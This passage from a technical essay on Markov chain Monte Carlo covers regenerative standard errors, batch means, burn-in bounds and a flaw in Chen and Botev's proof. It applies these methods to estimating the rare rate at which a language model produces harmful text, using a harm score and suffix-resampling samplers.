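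The proof needs one more step for the tour sum F if f can take very large values, because a rare huge value might fall in a long tour. This step uses the extra ε and Hölder's inequality to separate the size of f from the probability that the tour is still going. The step is unnecessary for a harm indicator, because F can't exceed M and so E[F²] can't exceed E[M²].

Bednorz, Łatuszyński and Latała (2008), in *A Regeneration Proof of the Central Limit Theorem*, later found the exact boundary. For a chain with a one-step minorization condition and an f with finite variance under π, the central limit theorem holds if and only if

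E[(F − θM)²] < ∞,

and σ² is this quantity divided by E[M]. So the moment that the regenerative formula estimates is finite precisely when averages along the chain have an ordinary √n error bar at all. A user who gives up regeneration because this moment is infinite would gain nothing by switching to another estimator of σ². When a minorization condition over several steps makes neighbouring tours dependent, Bednorz and colleagues add twice the covariance between them to the formula.

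Geometric ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) reports that regenerative estimation of averages works under significantly weaker conditions than Hobert and colleagues assumed. For bounded f, the moment results in *Multivariate strong invariance principles in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Banerjee and Vats, 2024) cover chains that are only polynomially ergodic, provided the order is above 2 and C(x) has a finite average under π.

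### Batch means and spectral estimators

The method of batch means estimates σ² without regenerations, which most MCMC users do not look for. It cuts a run of *n* steps into *a* batches of *b* consecutive steps, averages *f* within each batch, and estimates σ² by *b*/(*a* − 1) times the sum of squared differences between the batch averages and the overall average. The averages of long batches are nearly independent, so their spread shows how variable an average of *b* steps is. *Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations* (2013) prefers batch means to the regenerative and spectral methods because it is easy to implement and many software packages include it.

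The batch-based standard error depends on the batch size. Suppose that in the 40 steps above, the harmful texts are at steps 5 to 9, step 17, and steps 30 to 33. Eight batches of five steps give a standard error of 0.105, four batches of ten give 0.096, and two batches of twenty give 0.050. The regenerative formula doesn't require choosing a batch size, but its result depends on the minorization condition the user has found and on the coin flips.

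Both the batch length b and the number of batches a must grow with the run length n. If b stays fixed, the estimate converges to the wrong value because it leaves out covariances between steps in different batches. The estimate doesn't converge at all if a stays fixed; with 30 batches, its relative error stays at roughly 26% however long the run is.

It took some time to establish how fast the batches should grow. Jones and colleagues proved strong consistency for geometrically ergodic chains under a one-step minorization condition, at first assuming slightly more than four finite moments of f. *Regeneration and Fixed-Width Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms* gives a corrected version that needs slightly more than two, as regeneration does. *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2015) extended the result to polynomially ergodic chains and to several averages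 at once. But according to Banerjee and Vats, the batch sizes permitted by that theorem depended on an unknown constant, so nobody could check whether a given batch size was permitted.

Banerjee and Vats removed the unknown constant and the one-step condition. Their proof relies on a minorization condition that may span any number of steps. Practically every MCMC chain satisfies this condition, and the user never has to find it. For a geometrically ergodic chain and a bounded f, batch means are strongly consistent if the batch size is b = n^ν, with ν strictly between 1/2 and 1. For a run of a million steps, the theorem requires batches longer than 1,000 steps. It doesn't cover the popular choice b = n^(1/3), which gives batches of 100 steps, even though this growth rate minimises the mean squared error of the variance estimate in large samples.

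Spectral estimators apply the formula for σ² directly. They estimate the covariance at each lag from the run, give less weight to longer lags, and drop those beyond a cut-off. They too can be strongly consistent. Hobert and colleagues object that the best weighting is often unclear and that the method can require a lot of computation.

This history weakens Chen and Botev's claim that batch means lack the sound theoretical foundation of regeneration, which is their reason for recommending regeneration wherever it is available. They write that batch means require a stationary chain and that the necessary growth of the batches is very hard to determine, but Jones and colleagues had already proved consistency without assuming stationarity and given explicit growth conditions. Banerjee and Vats later established the same kind of guarantee for batch means under weaker assumptions. Regeneration's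 remaining advantages are that it needs no batch size and, possibly, that it behaves better in runs of realistic length.

### Performance in simulations

Jones and colleagues compared three methods on the same chains: regeneration, batch means with b = √n, and batch means with a fixed 30 batches. They used four statistical problems, including failure rates of nuclear-plant pumps and lip cancer in Scottish counties. They ran each chain 2,000 times, stopping each run once a 95% confidence interval was narrow enough, and counted how often the interval contained a precise independent estimate of the answer.

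In the paper's first version, from February 2005, every method's coverage was below 95% in all four problems. The shortfall was statistically significant in all four problems for the fixed 30 batches, in three for the growing batches, and in one for regeneration. Regeneration did better partly because it tended to run slightly longer before stopping. The October 2005 revision describes regeneration and growing batches as comparable and only the fixed number of batches as poor. On this evidence, letting the batches grow matters more than replacing them with tours.

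Banerjee and Vats repeated the comparison on a two-variable normal distribution with known variances. The regenerative estimates were closer to the true values than batch means, but took much more effort to set up. In their second example, a model of who survived the Titanic, they derived a two-step minorization condition and ran the sampler for a million steps without detecting any regenerations. Batch means worked normally on the same problem, and batches of just over √n steps gave stable results sooner than the smaller cube-root batches.

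### The Bayesian lasso

Chen and Botev tested the regenerative standard error on the Bayesian lasso, a form of linear regression that pulls coefficients towards zero. The chain is a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between redrawing the coefficients and redrawing a set of auxiliary variables. A regeneration can occur only when the new auxiliary variables fall inside a chosen box. They rarely do if the box is too small, but too large a box weakens the minorization condition, so the coin seldom lands heads. Chen and Botev used a pilot run to search for the best box.

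Their first data set covers 442 diabetes patients and ten predictors. In 5,000 steps they observed 3,369 regenerations, so the average tour lasted about 1.5 steps. They compared the regenerative standard errors with those from a first-order autoregressive approximation, which treats each value as a constant plus a fixed fraction of the previous value and random noise. The two methods agreed closely, and the autoregressive standard error was never the smaller. Both gave 0.75 for the coefficient of age. The regenerative and autoregressive standard errors were 3.0 and 3.4 for the coefficient labelled tc, and 1.8 and 2.1 for hdl.

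The second data set, on Boston house prices, has 506 homes and 13 predictors. The best box gave a regeneration probability of about 0.04, so a tour lasts about 25 steps on average. The standard errors again agreed with the approximation, with small differences in both directions. Chen and Botev attribute the drop in regenerations mainly to the lasso penalty, which was 0.613 for the houses and 0.004 for the patients. They warn that with a very large penalty, the chain may have to run for many steps to produce even the two regenerations that the formula requires.

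Agreement with an autoregressive approximation is fairly weak support. The approximation can itself be wrong, and both methods use the same run, so both would miss any region the chain never visited. Repeating the run many times and checking interval coverage, as Jones and colleagues did, would have been a more direct test. The results do show that the formula gives sensible numbers both when regenerations are plentiful and when they occur once in 25 steps.

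Because Chen and Botev start the chain from ν, the standard error requires no burn-in, although they estimate one from the same tour lengths.

### Error bounds for a run of finite length

Strong consistency concerns a run that grows without limit. Łatuszyński, Miasojedow and Niemiro (2011), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the mean square error for MCMC estimates*, bound the error of a finite one. Their scheme fixes a number n, runs the chain past step n, and stops at the next regeneration, so that the last tour is complete. The mean squared error is then at most

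(σ²/n)(1 + C₀/n), where C₀ = E[M²]/E[M].

The first factor is the usual large-sample variance. The second accounts for the overshoot past step n, whose average length is at most C₀. Stopping after a fixed number of tours instead gives a bound that also depends on the average tour length, which is usually unknown.

Chebyshev's inequality turns the bound into a confidence interval, but a wasteful one at high confidence. Łatuszyński and colleagues therefore run several independent chains and take the median of their estimates, which is far off only if at least half of the chains are. To be within ε of the truth with 95% confidence takes seven chains, each with

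n ≥ 8.35σ²/ε² + C₀.

When both ε and the allowed probability of failure are very small, the total number of steps is about ten times the number calculated from the ordinary interval, but the coverage is exact rather than approximate.

The values used for σ² and C₀ must be exact or proven upper bounds. Estimates from the run itself are not enough, because they could be wrong for the same reason as the average. The easiest case is a chain with P(x, y) ≥ s₀ν(y) for some constant s₀ > 0 and all x. A user can then regenerate with probability s₀ at every step, which gives C₀ = 2/s₀ − 1. If the chain also satisfies detailed balance, as Metropolis–Hastings chains do, σ² is at most (2 − s₀)/s₀ times the variance of a single value. The last state of each tour is also an exact, independent draw from π, and a tour takes 1/s₀ steps on average.

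In the three-text example, setting c = 4 makes s equal to 0.4 for every text, so C₀ = 4. A harm indicator has a variance of at most 1/4, so σ² is at most 1. To get within five percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, each of the seven chains needs 3,346 steps, or about 23,400 in total. The actual σ² for the share of full instructions is 0.75, and a user who knew this and trusted the normal approximation would have stopped after about 1,150 steps.

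If no constant s₀ is available, Łatuszyński and colleagues require a drift condition. The user must find a function V(x) ≥ 1 that shrinks on average by a factor λ < 1 at each step, except inside a set where the chain can regenerate. The user must also find a constant K that bounds the expected value of V after a step from that set. The limits on σ² and C₀ can then be calculated from λ, K and the regeneration probability in the set. Statisticians have worked out such constants for several standard models. Even when s₀ is available, Łatuszyński and colleagues remark that it usually shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, which makes the required run longer in proportion to 1/s₀.

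### Texts of limited length

Much of this theory deals with distributions over real numbers, where a chain can drift towards infinity and take arbitrarily long to return. Texts of bounded length are simpler because there are finitely many of them. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and stops after at most 100 of them, there are roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts.

On a finite set, any chain that is aperiodic and irreducible, meaning that it can get from every text to every other, meets the conditions for a strongly consistent standard error. After some number of steps k, such a chain has a positive probability of being at any text, wherever it started. Let κ be the smallest value of Pᵏ(x, y)/π(y) over all pairs of texts, which is positive because there are finitely many pairs. Every k steps multiply the largest total variation distance from π by at most 1 − κ, so the chain is uniformly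 ergodic. Choosing any text as the fixed return state gives a one-step minorization condition. The harm indicator is bounded, so all its moments are finite, and the weights exp(−βφ) used to recover the deployed harm rate lie between exp(−β) and 1.

Suffix resampling with full restarts qualifies because a restart can propose any completion the model can produce, including the current one, and the chain accepts the proposal with positive probability.

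This argument applies only in the limit, so it gives no information about a run of any given length. It allows κ to be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and doesn't guarantee that a run of practical length will ever come back to the fixed return state. Regenerations can be rare even in much smaller problems. In slides for a talk, Jones describes a sampler that accepted 391,804 proposals in a million steps but had a regeneration probability of at most two in a million under every minorization condition tried.

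Even frequent regenerations would not guarantee good coverage. In one of four simulated problems, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a set of tables of counts, out of about 34,000 possible tables. The chain was uniformly ergodic and the quantity was the average of an indicator, so every condition held, as it would for a harm rate. The true probability was 0.044, and the intervals from all three methods covered it noticeably less often than they should. Jones and colleagues suspect that the cause is the form of the interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, which is known to cover small probabilities poorly even when the draws are independent. Many harm rates are far below 0.044, and a run that contains no harmful text has an estimated standard error of zero.

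## Do total-variation bounds give a sound burn-in time?

A standard error measures an estimate's random scatter, not its bias. Before a chain converges to its target distribution π, the probability that its current text X_t is harmful can differ from the harmful share under π by up to the total variation distance between the distribution of X_t and π.

When harms are rare, the total variation distance must be very small. Suppose the target is the model distribution p itself, so that the user estimates the harm rate h directly from the chain, and suppose h is 0.00001. To estimate h to within 10%, the user must keep the bias below 0.000001, and a total variation bound guarantees this only if the bound is also below 0.000001. A more usual tolerance of 0.01 is a thousand times h, so it would allow the chain's harm probability to be anywhere from 0 to about 0.01.

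Tilting allows a larger total-variation distance. In the four-completion example with β = 5, the harmful share under π is 9.0%, so a distance of 0.0077 is small enough to recover h to within 10%. Without the tilt, the chain would need a distance of 0.0001.

### The Doeblin bound

The simplest rigorous burn-in comes from a minorization condition with the same constant for every state: P(x, ·) ≥ s₀ν(·) for all x. The Doeblin bound states that, from any starting text,

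‖P^t(x, ·) − π‖ ≤ (1 − s₀)^t.

The proof compares two copies of the chain. The first starts at x and the second starts from a draw from π, so the second has distribution π at every step. At each step, the copies share one coin flip, which lands heads with probability s₀. On heads, both copies move to the same draw from ν. On tails, each copy moves according to its own remainder distribution R. Each copy on its own still follows the transition probabilities P, for the same reason as in the split chain. Once the copies meet, they move together from then on.

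After t steps, the copies can differ only if all t flips came up tails, which has probability (1 − s₀)^t. For any event A, the two copies' probabilities of being in A differ by at most the probability that the copies are in different states. This argument, called coupling, proves the bound. Some convergence diagnostics similarly simulate two copies and record when they meet.

In the three-text example, setting c = 4 gave s₀ = 0.4. Ten steps then bring the distance below 0.01, and 28 steps bring it below 0.000001. Because the bound shrinks exponentially, a tolerance 10,000 times stricter requires less than three times as many steps. However, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/s₀, and it is difficult to find an s₀ that is not too small.

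### Drift conditions, and why their bounds are loose

Where no positive s₀ works for every state, Rosenthal's 1995 method requires the minorization condition only on a set C. Like the error bounds of Łatuszyński and colleagues, it adds a drift condition, which makes the chain keep returning to C. Qin and Hobert (2020), in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization in Markov chain convergence*, set out the two conditions. The user must find a function V(x) ≥ 0 and constants λ < 1 and L with

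E[V(X₁) | X₀ = x] ≤ λV(x) + L for every x,

and a constant s₀ > 0 with P(x, ·) ≥ s₀ν(·) whenever V(x) ≤ d. The set C contains the states with V(x) ≤ d, and d must exceed 2L/(1 − λ).

The coupling needs this last requirement because the two copies can now meet only when both are in C. If at least one is outside, the sum of their V values exceeds d. After one step, the expected sum is at most λ times its old value plus 2L, which is less than the old value exactly when the old value is above 2L/(1 − λ). So the pair drifts back towards C, where it gets another flip of the coin.

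In the resulting bound, the distance eventually shrinks by a factor of (1 − s₀)^r per step, where r is the share of steps on which the proof can count on both copies being in C:

r = log(1/B) / (log(A/(1 − s₀)) + log(1/B)),

with B = (1 + 2L + λd)/(1 + d) and A = 1 + 2λd + 2L.

One example is a chain on the real line that moves from x to a normal draw with mean x/2 and variance 3/4. Its target is the standard normal distribution, and its distance from the target eventually halves at each step. With V(x) = x², the drift constants are λ = 1/4 and L = 3/4. Choosing d = 4 makes C the interval from −2 to 2 and gives s₀ = 0.248. Then r is 0.166, and the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.954 per step. Reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 7 steps, but proving this with the bound takes about 97.

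Hobert and Jones wrote their 2001 article to teach MCMC users how to calculate a burn-in with this kind of analysis instead of guessing one. The calculated burn-in is often too large to use. Qin and Hobert applied a related bound, published by Baxendale in 2005, to the ten-dimensional version of the same chain. The true factor is still 0.5, but the bound gave 0.99993 after they tuned the drift function and the set C, which means about 66,000 steps for a hundredfold reduction.

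Qin and Hobert proved that no bound computed only from the constants in Baxendale's conditions can go below 0.922 for this chain, whatever drift function and set C the user chooses. Their proof relies on two requirements for C. It must have a large probability under π, so that the chain visits it often enough, and it must have a large s₀, which requires the next-step distributions from all its states to overlap. In many dimensions, typical states lie far apart, so any set big enough to be visited often contains states whose next-step distributions hardly overlap.

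Rosenthal's conditions are even stricter here because they require C to have a probability above one half. By Qin and Hobert's formula, the best possible factor for the 100-dimensional chain is then within 0.00000001 of 1. With that factor, it would take more than 500 million steps to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the distance from stationarity, which the chain actually achieves in 7 steps.

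A discrete example is closer to text. Suppose an odd number of points, at least five, lie on a circle, and the chain steps to either neighbour with equal probability. The set C must contain more than half of the points, and ν can only give probability to points that are one step away from every point in C. No such point exists, so Rosenthal's one-step conditions cannot hold, although the chain converges. A sampler that changes one token at a time has the same problem, because the texts in C would all have to be within one edit of some common text. Qin and Hobert note that conditions over several steps can give good bounds where the one-step conditions fail, but practical samplers hardly ever have a usable formula for several steps.

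Any guarantee built on these bounds is also loose. In *Rigorous confidence bounds for MCMC under a geometric drift condition*, Łatuszyński and Niemiro (2009) use Baxendale's result to calculate a burn-in and a run length that together put the average within a chosen distance of the truth with a chosen probability. They point out that any improvement in Baxendale's constants would tighten their own bounds. Qin and Hobert have since shown that, for one important class of chains, Baxendale's bound is already close to the best that anyone can derive from the drift and minorization constants alone. The chains in this class satisfy detailed balance, and no function has negatively correlated values at successive steps.

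### Chen and Botev's estimate

*Regenerative Simulation for the Bayesian Lasso* offers a compromise between such analysis and the usual practice of looking at plots. The user estimates the burn-in from the lengths of the observed tours and needs no drift function. For a geometrically ergodic chain whose first state is a draw from ν, Theorem 2.1 states that the total variation distance at step t is at most

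η/(t + 1) + O(exp(−at)), where η = (E[M²] − E[M]) / (2E[M])

and a is some positive constant. Chen and Botev ignore the exponential term and take η divided by the tolerance as an upper bound on the burn-in.

The constant η is the average number of steps since the last regeneration, measured at a random step of a long run. It is larger than half the average tour length when tour lengths vary a lot, because a random step is more likely to fall in a long tour. The eight tours in the earlier example have lengths that sum to 40 and squared lengths that sum to 260, so the estimate of η is (260 − 40)/80 = 2.75. For a tolerance of 0.01, the estimated burn-in is 2.75/0.01 = 275 steps.

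For the diabetes data, Chen and Botev estimate η at 1.0178 and the burn-in for a tolerance of 0.01 at about 101 steps. For the Boston housing data, η is about 51, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.1, and the burn-in is about 5,100 steps. If the housing chain had regenerated with probability 0.04 at every step, η would have been 24, so its tour lengths must vary more than they would under a constant regeneration probability.

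The autoregressive approximation, applied to the slowest-converging regression coefficient, gives far smaller estimates: about 5 steps for the diabetes data and 1 step for the housing data. Chen and Botev consider it too optimistic and their own estimate too conservative, and believe the true value lies between the two. Whether their estimate is in fact conservative depends on the proof of the theorem.

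### The gap in the proof

The first part of the proof correctly shows that the distribution of a state picked at random from the whole run X₀, …, X_t is within η/(t + 1) of π, plus an exponentially small term. Chen and Botev then claim that the distribution of the last state, X_t, is at least as close to π. They argue that a chain gets closer to its target as it runs, so the last state should be closer to π than a mixture that includes all the earlier ones.

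The distance never increases from one step to the next, but the errors at different steps can point in opposite directions and cancel in the mixture. Total variation distance is convex, so the mixture's distance from π is at most the average of the separate distances, whereas the lemma requires the reverse inequality. The mixture's distance can be much less than that average, and less than the smallest of the separate distances.

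Chen and Botev's mistake is in a single line, where they apply an inequality for sums to an average. For non-negative numbers g₁, …, g_t, min(Σgᵢ, 1) ≤ Σ min(gᵢ, 1), but the minimum of the average and 1 can exceed the average of the values min(gᵢ, 1). With g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 0, the first is 1 and the second is 1/2.

A chain with two states shows what can happen as a result. From state 0 it moves to state 1 with probability 0.999 and otherwise stays. From state 1 it always returns to state 0. Start at 0 and count every return to 0 as a regeneration. A tour then has length 2 with probability 0.999 and length 1 with probability 0.001, so

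E[M] = 1.999, E[M²] = 3.997 and η = 0.49975.

For a tolerance of 0.01, Chen and Botev's burn-in estimate is 50 steps. In the long run, the chain spends almost exactly half its time in each state, but it nearly always alternates, so its position remains predictable for a long time. The total-variation distance at step t is 0.49975 × 0.999^t. At step 50 the distance is 0.475, and the chain is in state 0 with a probability of about 98%. The distance does not fall below 0.01 until step 3,910.

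By contrast, the distribution of a state picked at random from steps 0 to 50 is within 0.0096 of the target, because the alternating errors cancel. This agrees with the prediction from the first part of the proof.

The example satisfies every assumption of Theorem 2.1 and doesn't contradict it. Any geometrically ergodic chain has a distance that shrinks exponentially, so the term O(exp(−at)) is enough by itself if its hidden constants are large, and the theorem would still hold with η replaced by zero. The error arises when the user drops this exponential term, the only one the bound needs, to calculate a burn-in time. The estimate does become safe for small enough tolerances, because η divided by the tolerance eventually exceeds the true burn-in, which grows at most logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. In the two-state chain at a tolerance of 0.00001, the estimate is about 50,000 steps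 and the true burn-in is about 10,800. But how small the tolerance must be depends on how fast the chain converges, which is what the user was trying to find out.

Almost perfect alternation may be rare in practice, and many samplers stay put often enough to prevent it. This is a reason to expect the estimate to be reasonable for some chains, but it isn't a proof, and the formula fails completely for a chain that alternates perfectly. The earlier stream of 100-token documents never converges, yet its η is 49.5 and its estimated burn-in is 4,950 steps. The theorem excludes this stream because it isn't geometrically ergodic, but tour lengths alone don't show whether a chain meets that condition.

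### A later version and a possible repair

Later that year, Chen and Botev (2018) repeated the theorem in *MCMC Convergence Diagnostics via Regeneration with Application to the Bayesian Lasso* without correcting it. They also wrote that the estimated burn-in "guarantees" the stated distance, a stronger claim that the two-state chain contradicts.

The same paper's second theorem does concern the last state. Let the elapsed time be the number of steps since the last regeneration. The theorem bounds the distance of X_t from π by twice the distance of the elapsed time from its own long-run distribution. The idea is sound, but the factor of two is unnecessary. If the current tour began k steps ago, the distribution of X_t depends on k but not on t, so X_t can be no further from π than the elapsed time is from its long-run distribution.

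This suggests a better estimate. The probability that the elapsed time at step t is k equals

u(t − k) × P(M > k),

where u(n) is the probability of a regeneration at step n, with u(0) = 1. A user can calculate the other values one by one from the tour-length distribution, since u(n) is the sum of P(M = m) u(n − m) over m from 1 to n. In the long run, u settles at 1/E[M]. Comparing the two distributions of k gives a bound on the distance at every step. For the two-state chain, the elapsed time is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, so the calculation gives the correct burn-in of 3,910 steps.

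Chen and Botev do not go this far, but recommend plotting the autocorrelation of the elapsed time instead of making a separate plot for every coordinate. The repaired estimate is also only as good as the estimated tour-length distribution. In the two-state chain, it depends on how many tours of length 1 the sample contains, and only one tour in a thousand has that length. A sample of 1,000 tours contains none 37% of the time, and the estimated chain then never converges. If the sample contains three, the estimated burn-in is about 1,300 steps, a third of the true value.

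### The bias of the run's average

A harm-rate estimate usually averages over a run instead of using only the last state, so the correct half of the proof, the half about a randomly picked state, is the more useful one. The expected value of the average over steps 0 to t is the probability that a randomly picked step has a harmful text, so the bound for a randomly picked state also bounds the bias of the average.

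There is a short argument for it. Let R be the number of steps after t that the chain would still need to finish its current tour. If the run had continued to the end of that tour, the expected number of harmful texts would be exactly π(H) times the expected number of steps. This is the ratio identity, which Wald's identity extends to a random number of tours. The bias comes entirely from the missing R steps, and each of them changes the total by at most 1. Therefore

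bias ≤ E[R]/(t + 1).

For an aperiodic chain, E[R] approaches η as the run grows, which gives Chen and Botev's first lemma.

To get a bound that holds at every t, with no unknown exponential term, write E[R] as a sum over all the steps at which the current tour could have begun. Each term contains the probability of a regeneration at that step. Replacing these probabilities by 1 gives

bias ≤ (E[M²] − E[M]) / (2(t + 1)).

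This is E[M] times larger than η/(t + 1). With tours of about 25 steps, as in the housing data, the constant grows from 51 to about 1,275. Lorden's inequality, the result behind the overshoot bound that Łatuszyński and colleagues use, does better for all but very short tours. It implies that E[R] is at most 2η at every step, so

bias ≤ 2η/(t + 1),

and the housing constant is 102. These bounds require a finite E[M²] and a start from ν, but not geometric ergodicity. They also hold for the reweighted estimate of h if the user applies them separately to the numerator and the denominator, since both are averages of functions with values between 0 and 1.

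The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the standard error in proportion to 1/√t, so the standard error is normally larger in a long run. But when harms are rare, the worst-case bound on the bias takes many steps to become small enough. To estimate a harm rate of 0.00001 to within 10%, the bound η/(t + 1) must fall to 0.000001, which takes η million steps. That is 51 million steps with the housing chain's η, whereas ten million independent completions give a relative standard error of 10%.

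The bound is pessimistic because it allows every missing step to be harmful. A user can estimate the bias itself from the tours. Number the texts in each tour from 0, add up the positions of all the harmful texts, and divide by the total number of steps. This estimates how many harmful texts the missing steps contain on average. Subtracting q times η and dividing by the run length gives the amount by which the average is too low. In the eight-tour example, with harmful texts at steps 5 to 9, 17 and 30 to 33, the positions sum to 35. The estimate is

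(35/40 − 0.25 × 2.75)/40 = 0.005,

compared with a worst-case bias of about 0.07 from η/(t + 1) and a standard error of 0.11. For this run, the bias is a minor concern.

### Comparing the two bounds

If the chain regenerates with the same probability s₀ at every step, the tour lengths are geometric and η = (1 − s₀)/s₀. For s₀ = 0.001, η is 999.

| Tolerance | Steps from η | Steps from Doeblin |
|---|---|---|
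| 0.01 | 99,900 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | 999,000,000 | 13,809 |

The gap is so large because the Doeblin bound applies to the last state, while the η bound applies to an average that includes the first few thousand steps. The chain may have been far from π during those steps, and their influence on the average fades only in proportion to 1/t. If the user drops the first 4,603 steps and averages over the next 99,900, the Doeblin bound limits the bias to 0.0001, a hundredth of the limit without a burn-in. So a burn-in is valuable even for averages, provided that the user has a proven s₀ to calculate it from.

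With geometric tours, the elapsed-time calculation bounds the total-variation distance at step t by (1 − s₀)^(t + 1), which agrees with the Doeblin bound. The slow 1/t rate comes from keeping the early steps in the average, not from regeneration itself.

### Limits on certifying convergence from output

All the regenerative estimates use moments of M, so the rare long tours that Jerison describes can make them inaccurate. Suppose a tour has length 2 with probability 0.99999 and length one million otherwise. Then 90% of runs with 10,000 tours contain no long tour. Such a run gives an estimate of 0.5 for η, but the true value is about 417,000, and in the long run the chain spends 83% of its time in long tours.

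Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) proved in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* that no statistic can avoid this kind of failure in general. They study the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for chains that converge faster. Their first lower bound uses two chains, each with two states, here called harmless and harmful. In both chains, the harmless state leads to the harmful one with a small probability, say 0.00001. The first chain has the same transition probabilities from the harmful state, while the second stays there with probability 1/2. The first chain has a spectral gap of 1 and a long-run harmful share of 0.00001, and the second has a gap of about 0.5 and a share of about 0.00002.

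The two chains behave identically until they reach the harmful state, and a run of 25,000 steps from the harmless state has at least a 75% chance of not reaching it. Any estimator must therefore give the same answer for both chains most of the time. Hsu and colleagues show that, for at least one of the chains, the estimator's error in the spectral gap is at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8.

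For some chains with d states, even when no state is especially rare, any method needs a run of length at least of order d log(d) divided by the spectral gap to estimate the gap to within a constant factor. The proof uses chains that differ only in how they leave a single state, so the run has to visit every state to tell them apart, which is impossible in practice with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts.

Hsu and colleagues also give a procedure that computes a valid confidence interval for the convergence time from one run, assuming only that the chain has finitely many states and satisfies detailed balance. The procedure estimates the transition probability between every pair of states and takes on the order of d³ operations for d states, so it suits chains with a modest number of states. Sorting texts into a few categories, such as refusals and partial answers, would not make the procedure applicable,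 because the sequence of categories is generally not a Markov chain.

A diagnostic might do better if it inspected the sampler's code as well as its output. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) considers one that receives a complete description of the chain's transition rule, its starting state and a correct upper limit on its convergence time. This diagnostic only has to distinguish a chain that is already fairly close to its target at step t from one that is still fairly far away at a later step ct.

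Even this is hard for a computer. With a given starting state, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class statistical zero knowledge, which computer scientists believe contains problems with no efficient solution. If the diagnostic must cover all starting states, the problem is coNP-hard, so an efficient solution would imply P = NP. Without an upper limit on the convergence time, and with t allowed to be exponentially large, it is PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Bhatnagar and colleagues stress that these results apply to all possible diagnostics, including ones not yet invented.

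These worst-case results rule out a method that works efficiently for every chain, but they don't rule out proofs about particular chains. The Doeblin bound is such a proof, because its constant s₀ covers every state, including those the run never visits. Using it for text requires establishing a value of s₀ from the structure of the sampler, and that value must be large enough to make a burn-in of roughly 1/s₀ steps, times a logarithmic factor, feasible.

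## Can a chain that samples text be made to regenerate?

The chain takes 1/π(x) steps on average to return to a particular text x, which is too long to be practical. Tilting hardly helps, because it multiplies a text's probability by at most exp(β). Even with exp(β) = 100,000, a text with p(x) = 10⁻³⁰ would recur at best once in 10²⁵ steps on average.

A full restart can make the chain regenerate, because the completion it proposes does not depend on the current text. If a restart is possible from every text, then each step has some chance of producing a text that is independent of the current one, and that chance is large enough to calculate.

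### A minorization condition from full restarts

Suppose suffix resampling picks a full restart with probability at least 1/L, where L is the maximum length in tokens, and suppose first that all texts have the same length. One way to get from x to y is to restart, propose y and accept it, so

P(x, y) ≥ (1/L) p(y) min(1, exp(β(φ(y) − φ(x)))).

No harm score exceeds 1, so both terms inside the minimum are at least exp(β(φ(y) − 1)). And p(y) exp(βφ(y)) is Zπ(y), by the definition of the tilted target. Therefore

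P(x, y) ≥ δπ(y), with δ = Z exp(−β)/L and Z = E_p[exp(βφ)].

This is a minorization condition with the same constant for every text and with ν = π, so δ can replace s₀ in the Doeblin bound. The condition also holds for texts of different lengths. The chance of a restart is then 1/|x|, and the acceptance rule contains the factor |x|/|y|. The restart chance times the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1/|x| and exp(β(φ(y) − φ(x)))/|y|, and replacing both lengths by L can only reduce it.

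Z is unknown, but it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so Z ≥ 1. The user therefore knows before the run starts that δ ≥ exp(−β)/L, even without knowing the harm rate h. This derivation takes a few lines for any language model, whereas users of Bayesian samplers like those Rosenthal analysed in *Minorization Conditions and Convergence Rates for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (1995) have to work out the constants separately for each statistical model.

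The constant δ can be very small, however, so the Doeblin bound can require many steps. If exp(β) = 100,000, a harm with a rate of one in 100,000 becomes about as common as all other outputs combined. The bound then requires about 4.6/δ steps to bring the total variation distance below 0.01. This is 460,000 steps if every move is a full restart, and 46 million if L = 100 and the restart is one of 100 equally likely cuts.

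The user can avoid the factor of L by proposing a full restart with probability ρ at each step and an ordinary suffix move otherwise. The chain accepts the restart with probability min(1, exp(β(φ(y) − φ(x)))), which has no length factor. Both kinds of move leave π unchanged, so the mixture does too, and δ becomes ρZ exp(−β). With ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed burn-in is 4.6 million steps for texts of any length.

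### How pessimistic is the bound?

Only full restarts contribute to δ, because the condition must hold for every starting text x, and no suffix move leads from x to a text y that begins with a different token. Moves that rewrite the last few sentences might account for most of a chain's progress, but the bound would be the same without them.

For a chain that makes only full restarts, however, the bound is exact in the worst case. A chain that starts from a text with harm score 1 moves to y with probability p(y) exp(β(φ(y) − 1)), which equals δπ(y) with δ = Z exp(−β). So at each step it makes an exact draw from π with probability δ and otherwise stays where it is. The probability that it has made no draw from π after t steps is (1 − δ)ᵗ.

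Rejection sampling is a simpler alternative to this chain. It draws completions from the model and keeps each one with probability exp(β(φ − 1)). The completions it keeps are independent, exact draws from π, and the proportion kept is again Z exp(−β). With exp(β) = 100,000, rejection sampling needs at most 100,000 completions on average for one exact draw, while the chain needs 460,000 for a draw guaranteed to be within 0.01 of π in total variation. Rejection sampling is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a certified sample and is willing to make only full restarts.

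Suffix moves could make the chain much faster than its guarantee, but the speedup is limited if the harm score is always 0 or 1. When texts have equal length, the chain accepts any move from a harmful text to a harmless one with probability exp(−β), wherever the cut is. Suppose h = 0.00001 and exp(β) = 100,000, so that half of π is harmful. A chain that starts from a harmful text then needs at least 67,000 steps before its chance of being harmful falls to 0.51. The guarantee of 460,000 steps is therefore at most seven times as long as necessary, and the guarantee of 46 million steps is at most about 700 times as long.

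A graded score relaxes this limit because the chain can move from full instructions to a refusal through partial instructions, and it accepts each smaller drop in score far more often than the single large one. The time this saves depends on the model and the judge, and has to be measured.

### Counting restarts as regenerations

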